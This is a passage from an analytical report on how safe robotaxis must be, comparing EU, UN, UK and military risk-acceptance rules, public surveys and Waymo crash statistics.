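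However, the figure of 10⁻⁷ appears only in a footnote, as an "indicative" criterion that "could be considered" when a system enters the market. The regulation's main text requires the manufacturer to define its own acceptance criteria, taking into account, where available, accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art. A manufacturer may use another measure and method if it can show that they lead to an absence of unreasonable risk. The company in the example could therefore miss the target and still apply for approval on other grounds.

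The figure counts deaths per hour of operation, and the Commission based it on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. It combines passenger and pedestrian deaths and leaves out injuries. The footnote does not specify whether a death counts when another driver was entirely to blame. A fleet that is often hit from behind would look much worse if such deaths counted. The figure is also not directly comparable with civil aviation's limit, which counts catastrophic events rather than individual deaths.

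In voluntary guidance on the regulation, the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) describes the target as an example drawn from aggregated data. It notes that these data leave out how well competent and careful drivers perform, although the regulation requires manufacturers to consider this where they can. Manufacturers may instead use rates of injury or collision, or the energy of impacts. The choice matters because a company whose cars have many minor bumps but few serious crashes would do better on deaths than on collisions. The JRC also suggests that manufacturers may take into account the public's low acceptance of crashes by automated vehicles, and that it may be good practice to raise the criteria over time.

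The JRC warns against simply adding up the residual risks from different scenarios. The risks that remain after normal testing mostly arise in rare conditions, and a valid method must account for this. Heavy fog, for example, may weaken two sensors at once, so an engineer who treats their failures as independent will get the wrong total. A fixed number suits engineers because they can divide it among the parts of a system, but the accuracy of that division depends on assumptions such as independence.

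In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules, mainly for automated parking, but did not change the footnote or the definition of unreasonable risk.

### Unreasonable risk and the careful driver

The vehicle standard ISO 26262 defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk", where a risk is unreasonable if people judge it unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts. This definition mostly acknowledges that someone must supply a criterion. It suits standards committees because their members can agree on the wording without agreeing on the amount of risk.

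A 2022 European Commission regulation gives a more definite meaning to unreasonable risk, defining it as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This is close to GAMAB. If the robotaxis replaced drivers who had the American death rate, they would meet this definition but miss the target in the footnote by a factor of two.

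In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted a regulation on automated driving, listed as number 185 by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It requires a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver (UN News, 2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reported the same two requirements in a parallel draft. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of that draft, found no quantitative performance requirement in it. Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to session records published with GRVA's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

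The delegates and their advisers still disagree about what "unreasonable risk" means. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), by the engineering association SAE, proposes that a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity create an unreasonable risk within the operational design domain. The proposal rightly avoids treating every fault as unacceptable, but it is circular because it doesn't specify how frequent or severe a fault must be to become unacceptable.

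The careful driver standard comes from British traffic law, under which a person drives carelessly if their driving falls below what is expected of a competent and careful driver. Courts apply this test to one person's conduct on one occasion. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 turned it into a goal for a whole class of vehicles. The government must write its safety principles so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and so that road safety in Great Britain will be better with them than without them. The second requirement covers robotaxis that have a low death rate but make roads less safe overall by replacing walking and bus journeys, an effect that a comparison of death rates would miss.

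Careful drivers are harder to beat than average ones because they are sober, rested and within the speed limit. NHTSA attributed about 30 per cent of American road deaths in 2023 to crashes involving a drunk driver. Excluding those deaths but keeping the same driving hours lowers the human baseline to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which the fleet still beats. The fleet would fail if careful drivers had less than 56 per cent of the average death rate, and excluding deaths caused by speeding and phones might bring them below that level. National statistics do not show whether the fleet beats careful drivers, because they do not record how many hours careful people drive.

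There is also more than one way to apply the test. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a proposal to the UN group, would have manufacturers explain how they use the concept, and would allow approaches based on a reference driver and approaches based on behaviour. An engineer using a reference driver might simulate one with a set reaction time and check whether the car avoids every collision that this driver would avoid. An assessor looking at behaviour might check whether the car slows down near a school as a careful person would. A car could pass one check and fail the other. The careful driver is a useful standard for someone injured in a crash because a single bad manoeuvre counts, however good the fleet's record.

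### The fleet under each rule

The calculations give the following results:

| Rule | Threshold | The fleet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALARP, with HSE's limits for the public | 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million deaths per person per year | About 1.5 in a million | Company must consider further reduction |
| GAMAB and positive risk balance | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour (American average) | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Passes |
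| Minimum endogenous mortality | 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | Passes for the average resident |
| EU indicative target | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Fails |
| EU definition of unreasonable risk | Risk of comparable manual driving | 44 per cent below the American average | Passes with an American baseline |
| Careful and competent drivers | No agreed number | 2 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | Depends on how safe careful drivers are |

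The disagreement would remain even with perfect data, since the table already assumes a known death rate. Part of it comes from the choice of denominator. Doubling the fleet doubles the risk per resident but leaves the risk per hour unchanged, so a growing company will prefer to count by the hour and a city council may prefer to count by the resident. The rest comes from the choice of standard. A comparison with human drivers becomes harder to pass as human driving improves, whereas MEM does not depend on human driving. A company that may choose its own rule can therefore influence whether its risk is judged tolerable.

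### What a total hides

Most of these calculations add all deaths together. Suppose now that pedestrians account for 80 per cent of the fleet's deaths, compared with about 18 per cent of American road deaths in 2023. The yearly deaths over the same 7.3 million hours would be:

| Group | Human drivers | Robotaxis | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 0.47 | 1.17 | 2.5 times as many |
| Everyone else | 2.15 | 0.29 | 86 per cent fewer |
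| Total (rounded separately) | 2.63 | 1.46 | 44 per cent fewer |

The fleet still passes the comparison with human drivers, but pedestrians are about two and a half times as likely to die as before. A person who walks everywhere and never takes a taxi bears more risk and gets little in return.

The 80 per cent is a hypothetical figure for testing the rules, not a forecast. Waymo, which runs a large American robotaxi service, has reported far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The 18 per cent is also a national average, and pedestrians make up a larger share of deaths in cities. If they made up more than 44 per cent of human drivers' victims, the robotaxis would reduce pedestrian deaths too. Still, robotaxis could conceivably shift the share of deaths towards pedestrians. By eliminating drunk driving and speeding, their software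 may prevent many deaths inside vehicles while continuing to misjudge people on foot, as Uber's did in Tempe.

HSE has met the same problem with domestic gas. Between 1994/95 and 1998/99, the average yearly risk of death from gas across Great Britain was 1 in 1,510,000, low enough to count as broadly acceptable. But some landlords were saving money by skipping simple checks on heating systems, which put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE gave more weight to the concern about these tenants than to the average, so it took enforcement action against the practice and publicised the need for annual checks.

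European law also gives pedestrians some protection. Under the 2022 regulation, a car must not prioritise its occupants' lives over those of people outside it when a collision threatens. The regulation also prohibits weighing lives by personal characteristics and requires manufacturers to consider how vulnerable each road user is. These provisions govern the choices a car makes in an emergency. A car can comply with all of them and still kill more pedestrians than a human driver would, if its sensors detect pedestrians too late for it to have a choice.

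Totals also don't show how deaths are grouped in time. The fleet's average of 1.46 a year could mean one death roughly every eight months, or no deaths for ten years and then about 15 in a day after a faulty software update. HSE has a separate criterion for the second kind of risk. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. It derived this limit from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the number may not be valid for other kinds of hazard, so one cannot simply apply it to a fleet of cars. But the public would probably react very differently to 15 deaths in one day than to 15 spread over a decade.

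### Net risk and the cost of delay

Philip Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen agree that a fleet should cause less harm overall than human drivers do, but argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that this is not enough. They say the fleet must also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, avoid driving negligently, and meet other legal and ethical requirements. In their view, reducing overall harm does not make up for failing any of these.

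Existing law supports them on negligence and defects. A court does not excuse a driver who runs a red light because she has driven safely for 20 years, and a manufacturer has to recall cars with a dangerous fault even if they are safer on average than its competitors' cars. Without similar duties for robotaxis, a company could leave a known fault uncorrected for as long as its total risk stayed below that of human drivers. ALARP would also require the company to correct the fault if the correction were cheap, because a cheap correction is reasonably practicable whatever the total risk.

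The main reply is that delay also leads to deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made this case in 2017 in *The Enemy of Good*. They compared introducing automated cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Early introduction saved more lives in nearly all of the hundreds of scenarios they tested, which varied in how fast the cars spread and improved. In some, the difference over several decades reached hundreds of thousands of American lives.

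The study predates any large driverless service, and its results are scenarios, not forecasts. It treated all lives alike, so its results don't address objections about who dies. Its conclusion also depends on early cars being safer than human drivers and on the public continuing to accept them. A developer that wrongly believes its cars are safer would cause deaths by launching early, and a serious crash could produce a backlash that delays better systems.

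If the invented fleet of robotaxis replaces human driving hour for hour, each year of delay means about 1.86 more deaths among people who are not on foot and about 0.70 fewer among pedestrians. Someone who counts every life equally will want to launch, while someone who thinks a company may not endanger one group to protect another will want to wait, even though waiting leads to more deaths in total.

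HSE's reasoning accommodates both views. HSE points out that electricity kills several people every year but saves many more by providing light and heat and powering life support machines, and it does not require the two groups to be the same. This is hard to reconcile with a strict ban on making any group worse off. However, HSE also sets an upper limit on the risk to each individual on grounds of equity, and its calculations mainly weigh costs and benefits only below that limit. Applied to the fleet, this approach would allow some increase in risk to pedestrians, but the company could not justify an unlimited increase by pointing to lives saved elsewhere.

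The company also has options besides launching and waiting. It could run its cars more slowly on streets with many pedestrians, or set them to brake on weaker evidence. These measures would have to cut pedestrian deaths by about 60 per cent to bring them back to the level under human drivers. Passengers would have slower and less comfortable journeys and the company would earn less, but most of the benefit to other road users could remain. Koopman and Widen's argument is most persuasive where such measures are available, because the company then cannot claim that the lives saved depend on the added risk to pedestrians.

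### Setting out benefit and risk for each group

In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2023), Zoe Porter, Ibrahim Habli, John McDermid and Marten Kaas of the University of York propose a way to examine such trade-offs group by group. They extend the safety case into an ethics assurance case, a structured argument that using a system is ethically acceptable in a particular setting. Their example is a hypothetical robotaxi service in a city centre.

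The argument has four main principles. The developer shows how the system benefits each affected group (beneficence) and identifies the harms to each group, the measures against them and the residual risk (non-maleficence). It also considers how far people keep control over what affects them (respect for personal autonomy). The top-level claim is that the benefits, tolerable residual risks and effects on autonomy must be distributed fairly across the groups (justice). Transparency supports these principles because outsiders need to see the evidence to challenge the argument.

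For the invented fleet, the developer would have to treat passengers and pedestrians separately. Passengers get a ride, face a risk that has probably fallen, and can choose another form of transport. Pedestrians face a higher risk and can refuse it only by staying off the streets where the cars drive. The 44 per cent fall in total deaths is relevant to the argument about benefits, but it cannot support the claim about fairness. To defend that claim, the developer might show that it has taken every reasonable measure to protect pedestrians, or that they benefit in some other way, for example if most of them also use the taxis.

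The pattern leaves several decisions to judgement. Someone has to choose the groups, and a category as broad as "pedestrians" may hide a much higher risk to children, or to people who walk along fast roads at night. Someone also has to decide how much passenger convenience can offset a given risk to others, and the pattern has no formula for this. Two careful teams could fill in the same argument for the same fleet and disagree about whether the distribution is fair. They would at least be disagreeing about a stated premise, such as whether a pedestrian's occasional taxi ride makes up for the added danger of crossing the road, which people who live in the city can judge for themselves.

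## How far the parties disagree, and why data seldom settle it

The calculations for the invented robotaxi fleet assumed that its death rate was known. In practice nobody knows it, so people can disagree about how much risk there is as well as how much is tolerable. A company and a regulator might both accept one death per ten million hours of driving but expect different death rates from the same car. Or they might both expect two deaths per ten million hours, a rate that only the company accepts.

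The parties disagree about how much risk there is and about how much is tolerable. More data can settle only the first disagreement, and only slowly, because deaths are rare. The less risk a party tolerates, the more miles a fleet has to drive before anyone can show that it meets that party's standard.

### How much safer the public wants automated cars to be

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, showed 499 people scenarios with different death rates and measured how many accepted each one. According to CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Cars* (2018), the respondents lived in the Chinese city of Tianjin, and they saw the risk either as deaths per kilometre or as deaths per head of population. They could answer "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". When the researchers compared the death rates that people would accept from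 human drivers and from self-driving cars, they found that self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe to be tolerable, which means 75 to 80 per cent fewer deaths. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's.

ASIS, an association of security professionals, applied the lower of these demands to a worldwide rate of 17.4 road deaths per 100,000 and calculated an acceptable rate of about three to five. The researchers were more cautious in an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, where they called the results of their single survey "not conclusive" and hoped to repeat it in more countries.

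*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three US studies. In one, 1,745 people said how much safer than the average driver a ride-hailing car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver whose safety record the company had measured. Only 11 per cent would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 per cent safer than average, the level at which Kalra and Groves had found early introduction saves the most lives. At 75 and 90 per cent safer, fewer people would ride in the self-driving car than with an equally safe human driver.

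The respondents also estimated what share of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66 per cent. People who thought highly of their own driving demanded a safer car. That is reasonable if they are right about their driving, but most of them cannot be right. Another survey, of 896 people, used rankings instead of crash reductions and found the same pattern. Half of them placed themselves at or above the 76th percentile of American drivers for safety.

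Shariff and his co-authors then tested whether correcting this overconfidence would lower people's demands. They told half of 1,925 online workers that people tend to overrate themselves. Those workers rated their own driving lower, at the 61st percentile on average instead of the 73rd. They also demanded less of human drivers, but their demands of self-driving cars did not detectably change. Overconfidence may therefore explain less of what people demand of self-driving cars than the first two surveys suggested. Across the whole experiment, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79 per cent of drivers, compared with 68 per cent for a human driver.

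Newer work supports the general finding but does not update the numbers. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reviews a 2020 experiment in which matching human safety was again far from enough for the public. It also reports a 2018 study by Hulse and colleagues, who found that pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did. That result is hard to reconcile with the assumption that people outside the car will tolerate less risk from it than people inside. But most surveys ask how dangerous people find the machine, and few ask the same about the human drivers around them, so it is hard to know what pedestrians were comparing the cars with.

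### What a survey answer can show

These surveys are good evidence that many people want automated cars to be much safer than human drivers, but poor evidence of exactly how much safer. The questions were hypothetical, and respondents gave up nothing by demanding more safety, whereas a real passenger might accept less safety for a cheaper ride. Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that actual behaviour could differ substantially.

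The wording of questions also matters. The survey of 896 people gave examples of cars that were 10 or 50 per cent safer than the average human, but asked what percentage of drivers the car should outperform. Some respondents may have confused the two measures. Timing may also have had an effect, since the experiment with online workers took place in May 2018, two months after the Tempe crash.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week. Those passengers evidently accept the risk as they understand it, but their choice does not show what a pedestrian on the same street would accept.

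No study appears to have asked developers, fleet operators, regulators and the public the same question about the same risk, so the size of their disagreement is unknown. Their published positions are hard to compare because companies cite crash reductions, European regulators refer to careful drivers or deaths per hour, and survey respondents say how many times safer a car should be.

Officials are not always more cautious than companies. In the Colorado transport department's notice *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state highway safety offices, complained that people had expected automated vehicles "to be flawless" while quietly accepting the record of human drivers. Officials in some large cities remain reluctant to admit Waymo, but Infobae reports that they cite traffic disruption and lost driving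 jobs, which better crash statistics would not address.

### Analysts who rate the same hazard differently

Experts can disagree about the size of a risk before a car has driven a mile. Under ISO 26262, engineers grade each hazardous event for severity (S1 to S3), exposure, meaning how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters (E1 to E4), and controllability, meaning how easily people can still avoid harm (C1 to C3). Higher numbers are worse. The three grades determine an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the strictest development work. The standard sets the level in a table, which can be reproduced by adding the three numbers: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

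Suppose two analysts consider a car that brakes hard for no reason. One expects deaths (S3), thinks the situation common (E4) and doubts that the driver behind can react (C3), so she gets level D. The other is slightly more optimistic on every point (S2, E3, C2) and gets level A. A difference of one grade on each scale has moved the result from the highest integrity level to the lowest.

In *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (2017), Siddartha Khastgir and colleagues attributed the variation between ratings to differences in the experts' knowledge and experience. They proposed rules that tie the grades to measurable quantities such as speed, and tried them out with safety experts in workshops. Such rules can make analysts more consistent, but the analysts can still all be wrong, and somebody has to decide which speed separates one grade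 from the next.

Interpreting past crashes also requires judgement. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared driverless cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, whereas human drivers often report nothing. The researchers therefore read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. Agreement between two of the three researchers settled a case, and they discussed the rest together.

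For Waymo's cars with nobody at the wheel, they answered "yes" for 25 crashes, "maybe" for 39 and "no" for 308. These cars had driven 50 million miles, and human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. The result depends heavily on which answers count:

| Crashes counted | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" only | 0.50 | 88 per cent fewer |
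| "Yes" and "maybe" | 1.28 | 68 per cent fewer |
| All | 7.45 | 83 per cent more |

The researchers published the middle figure, which treats every doubtful case as a crash. Counting all 372 would be unfair to Waymo because the figure for human drivers leaves out unreported minor bumps.

### How many miles without a death

Counting deaths avoids most of these judgements, but it takes a very long time. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is F per mile, and that deaths occur independently and at a constant rate. The probability that it drives n miles without killing anyone is then

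P(no deaths) = e^(−Fn)

To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below F, the fleet must drive so far without a death that a fleet with rate F would manage it with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting e^(−Fn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

n = −ln(1 − C) / F

At 95 per cent confidence, the distance or time a fleet must drive without a death is about 3.0 (−ln(0.05)) divided by the target death rate. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this formula in *Driving to Safety* (2016) to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got about 275 million miles. They calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. For the European target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the formula gives about 30 million hours. The invented fleet of 1,000 taxis would have to drive for about four years without a death.

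If a single death occurred, the fleet would need to drive about 435 million miles to support the same claim. The respondents in Tianjin wanted a stricter standard, with the fleet four to five times as safe as human drivers. To show that, it would have to drive between 1.1 and 1.4 billion miles without a death.

A fleet can easily fail this test even if it is safer than human drivers. One that is twice as safe has only a 22 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one that is four times as safe has a 47 per cent chance. A death within that distance therefore does not show that a fleet is worse than human drivers. The company may just need to drive more miles to prove how the two compare.

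### Software updates and new cities

In 2016 no fleet had come close to Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million driverless miles. Waymo had driven 271.3 million by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million every three months, so it has almost certainly passed 275 million since. But those miles would support Kalra and Paddock's conclusion only if nobody had died and the underlying death rate had stayed the same throughout.

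Every software update can change the fatality rate. If a company spread 275 million miles evenly over ten versions of its software, each version would have 27.5 million. Even with no deaths, those miles would show only that a version's rate was below about 11 per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate. The company can combine the versions, but it has to assume that the newest one is at least as safe as its predecessors. A faulty update could also cause several deaths at once, which would break the assumption that deaths are independent.

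Waymo combines the miles driven by different software versions. It points out that separating them would weaken the statistics, that recent driving makes up most of the total, and that researchers routinely combine different manufacturers' systems when they study automatic braking. This is a fair way to estimate the effect of Waymo's cars so far, but it is less helpful to an official deciding whether to allow next month's software.

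New cities raise the same difficulty. Waymo (2026) added Atlanta to its analysis in June. By the end of that month its cars had driven 8.6 million miles there without a crash that caused serious injury or death, whereas human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 15 per cent chance of the same record, so the apparent 100 per cent reduction could be due to chance. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has yet to launch, or to other companies.

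### The robotaxi record in 2026

The best current comparisons come from Waymo and from the IIHS researchers. Both cover ordinary streets and leave out motorways.

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to June 2026 | July 2021 to December 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, in five areas | 50 million, in four areas |
| Human baseline | Police-reported crashes, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most | Police-reported crashes across whole urban areas |
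| Crashes that a person would report | Not among its main results | 68 per cent fewer |
| Crashes with any injury | 82 per cent fewer | 81 per cent fewer |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 95 per cent fewer | No comparison |
| Crashes with pedestrians | 93 per cent fewer with injuries | One crash, too few to tell |
| Fatal crashes | No separate figure | None, with about 1.1 expected |

The two analyses produce closely matching results for injuries, although they treat unreported crashes in opposite ways. Waymo raises the figure for human drivers to include the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported to police. The IIHS researchers leave that figure unchanged and remove minor Waymo crashes. The match strengthens the case that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

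However, Waymo and the IIHS researchers disagree widely about how often human drivers crash. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS researchers put it at 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for only a small part of the gap. The IIHS area also includes Oakland and other places around the bay, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the region where it drives most, which tend to be denser and have more crashes. Waymo's figures show that its cars have 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, and the IIHS figures imply about 76 per cent fewer.

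The IIHS found a 35 per cent reduction in all reportable crashes in San Francisco, compared with 76 per cent in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the gap may reflect inconsistent police reporting more than differences in driving.

Waymo would meet the standard of the Tianjin survey on injury crashes, where an 82 per cent reduction makes its cars about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers, but not on reportable crashes, where a 68 per cent reduction makes them only about three times as safe. The survey's respondents had judged deaths, however, and Waymo says it has too few miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes. It does not list fatal crashes separately, so there may have been some. Its figures imply about three crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58.

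The IIHS researchers found no fatal crashes, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same result. Evidence this weak shifts opinion only modestly, so people who reason correctly from it can still disagree. Someone who saw a 50 per cent chance that the cars were four times as safe as human drivers, and otherwise thought them no safer, should now raise that figure to about 70 per cent. A sceptic who began at 10 per cent should raise it only to about 20.

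Critics also question the comparison with average drivers. Infobae reports the argument that comparing new cars that have expensive sensors with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with claims for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims. This answers the objection about old cars but not the one about distracted drivers.

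Waymo compares its software in simulation with an alert, unimpaired driver, but neither such drivers nor careful ones have a recorded crash rate. Teoh and colleagues accept that a fleet is not "safe" just because its crash rate is lower than the average human driver's.

Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. In the IIHS sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes involved a car with nobody in it. Only property was damaged in 81 per cent of the crashes with an empty car, compared with 55 per cent of those with someone on board. Waymo replies, persuasively, that airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether anyone is in its car, have fallen by a similar amount.

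Philip Koopman raises another objection to such totals, telling reporters that company dashboards can serve as public relations that plays down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Both points limit what a city elsewhere can infer from the reduction in injuries on those roads, though they cast little doubt on the reduction itself.

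### Who bears the remaining doubt

Koopman (2023), in *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, treats the governance of deployment as the leading ethical issue, and asks who decides what is safe enough and on what data. The company holds most of the data. An outsider needs both the number of crashes and the miles driven to calculate a crash rate, but American law requires companies to report only the crashes. Teoh and colleagues found 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars that might have been reported to the police, but could not calculate a rate because Cruise had not published its mileage. They could calculate one for Waymo only because it chooses to publish its mileage.

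Even the independent study therefore relies on Waymo's mileage and on crash descriptions written by companies. Nearly all of those descriptions were redacted, some entirely. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but the institute also calls for better federal monitoring.

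Companies also have evidence that does not depend on waiting for new crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo uses its own safety case to decide whether each release is safe enough before it goes into service, then checks that decision against the crash record. This order is sensible, but outsiders have to trust simulations and acceptance criteria that the company chose.

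While doubt remains, the party that has to prove its case will usually lose, even if it is right. Suppose a fleet has driven 50 million miles and the law requires 95 per cent confidence. If the company must prove that its cars are safer than human drivers, it will fail even if they have caused no deaths, because that record shows only that the death rate is below about 6 per 100 million miles, which is more than five times the human rate. If the authority must instead prove that the cars are more dangerous, there must have been at least three deaths, and a fleet twice as deadly as human drivers has only about a 10 per cent chance of causing that many.

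When the company must prove that its cars are safe, it loses money during the delay, and human drivers may kill people in crashes that a safer car would have avoided. If the authority must instead prove that the cars are dangerous, people on the road bear the risk, and some may die before the evidence is strong enough to stop the fleet. An authority also shifts the burden when it lowers the confidence it requires from 95 to 80 per cent. This reduces the requirement from 275 million death-free miles to about 148 million, but increases the chance of approving a dangerous fleet.

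An authority can limit the harm from a wrong decision by letting a fleet grow in stages. Over its first million miles, even a fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would cause only about 0.1 deaths on average, so a small fleet does little harm while people know least about it. Injuries and near misses can then give some warning before the fleet expands. The company and the authority may still disagree about how good the record must be at each stage.

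## Who has the authority to accept residual risk

If the rules allow more than one answer and there is too little crash data to choose between them, the outcome depends on who has the authority to accept the risk. *Risk acceptance*, guidance for developers from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, states that the bodies approving an autonomous system must accept its residual risk. Some of these bodies apply clear criteria, such as ALARP, while others may need an ad hoc justification, which leaves more to the judgement of the person who signs.

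Arrangements for accepting residual risk differ in who signs, what evidence that person sees, who can object beforehand, and who bears the consequences if the decision is wrong. Armed forces have some of the most explicit arrangements, because they knowingly expose their own people to dangerous machines.

### Rank and risk in American defence

The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. Under this definition, a risk of any size is acceptable only if an official accepts it. The official must do so before the system exposes anyone to the hazard.

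Engineers first grade the severity and likelihood of a possible accident. The highest of the four severity grades, "catastrophic", covers accidents that could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. A matrix combines the two grades into a risk level of high, serious, medium or low. The US Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering defence systems, assigns each level to an official. For a hazard that could kill someone, this gives:

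| Likelihood | Risk level | Who accepts the risk | Must the users' representative agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, probable or occasional | High | Component acquisition executive, who heads procurement for a whole service | Yes |
| Remote | Serious | Program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes | Yes |
| Improbable, generally less than one in a million | Medium | Program manager | No |

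During a test, the users' representative is the command responsible for the people, equipment and environment exposed to the risk. The representative must be at a level equivalent to the official who accepts the risk, so the official cannot outrank the users.

The likelihood grade therefore determines who decides. If analysts move a potentially fatal hazard from "remote" to "improbable", the decision passes from the program executive officer to the program manager, and the users lose their veto. The program manager is responsible for cost, schedule and performance, and the lead systems engineer, who assesses the hazards, works for the program manager. So the team that would find it convenient to keep the decision also produces the estimate that lets it do so. Competent analysts can honestly differ by a grade, so the decision can pass to the program manager without anyone cheating. The standard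 offers some protection by preferring representative data to verbal judgement and by giving both contractor and government access to the hazard records.

The severity grades are also coarse. One death, fifty deaths and the loss of a $10 million aircraft with nobody on board all count as catastrophic, so at a given likelihood the same official accepts the risk in all three cases. The public has no representative in the decision. If the Army tested a driverless supply truck on a public road, its analysts would have to consider pedestrians, but only the users' representative would have to agree to a serious or high risk.

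Under the guidance, programmes should try to design a hazard out before they resort to protective devices, warnings or, last of all, procedures and training. For the two highest severity grades, they should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. Uber relied on a trained safety driver as the main safeguard in Tempe, which would have been hard to defend under this guidance.

If accident reports or users' experience show that a hazard is more dangerous than the official believed when accepting the risk, someone has to accept the revised risk. The government must keep the records behind each formal decision for the life of the system, so an official who accepts too much risk leaves evidence of it. However, American service members generally cannot sue the government for injuries related to their service.

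Officials may still be unsure who should sign to accept a risk. The US Air Force's *AFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AFLCMCSUP* (2023), a set of safety rules for one of its procurement centres, sends such cases to a safety official, who asks the relevant policy authorities for direction. The centre also keeps a database of the serious and high risks that senior officials have accepted.

### British duty holders

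Britain's Ministry of Defence makes named individuals responsible for risk to life. It adopted this system after a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, and an independent review by Charles Haddon-Cave criticised how the ministry and its contractors had managed the aircraft's safety.

The current rules are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 5* (2026). They apply "duty holding" to military activities that carry a credible and foreseeable risk to life where ordinary arrangements do not control it well enough, or where regulations demand it. There are four levels of duty holder:

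- The executive duty holder leads one of the four main areas of defence. The Chief of Defence Staff, for example, leads the armed forces.
- The senior duty holder is typically the chief of a military command, and sets how much risk the two levels below may hold.
- The operating and delivery duty holders manage the risk closer to the activity.

Every duty holder below the top level must accept a letter of appointment. Duty holders must ensure that the risk to life is both as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and tolerable. They should control enough money to reduce the risk, or have enough influence over those who do. A duty holder who cannot reduce a risk sufficiently must refer it upwards, and it may eventually reach the Secretary of State. By then the activity should have stopped, unless there is an overwhelming operational need that ministers have already endorsed. The ministry concedes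 that a duty holder may be unable to stop an essential activity during operations.

Equipment suppliers provide a safety case or similar evidence, report any failure to meet the agreed safety criteria, and agree a plan with the duty holder, but they do not accept the risk. This separates the people who make the case for a machine from the person who decides to use it. The American arrangement separates them only for the larger risks.

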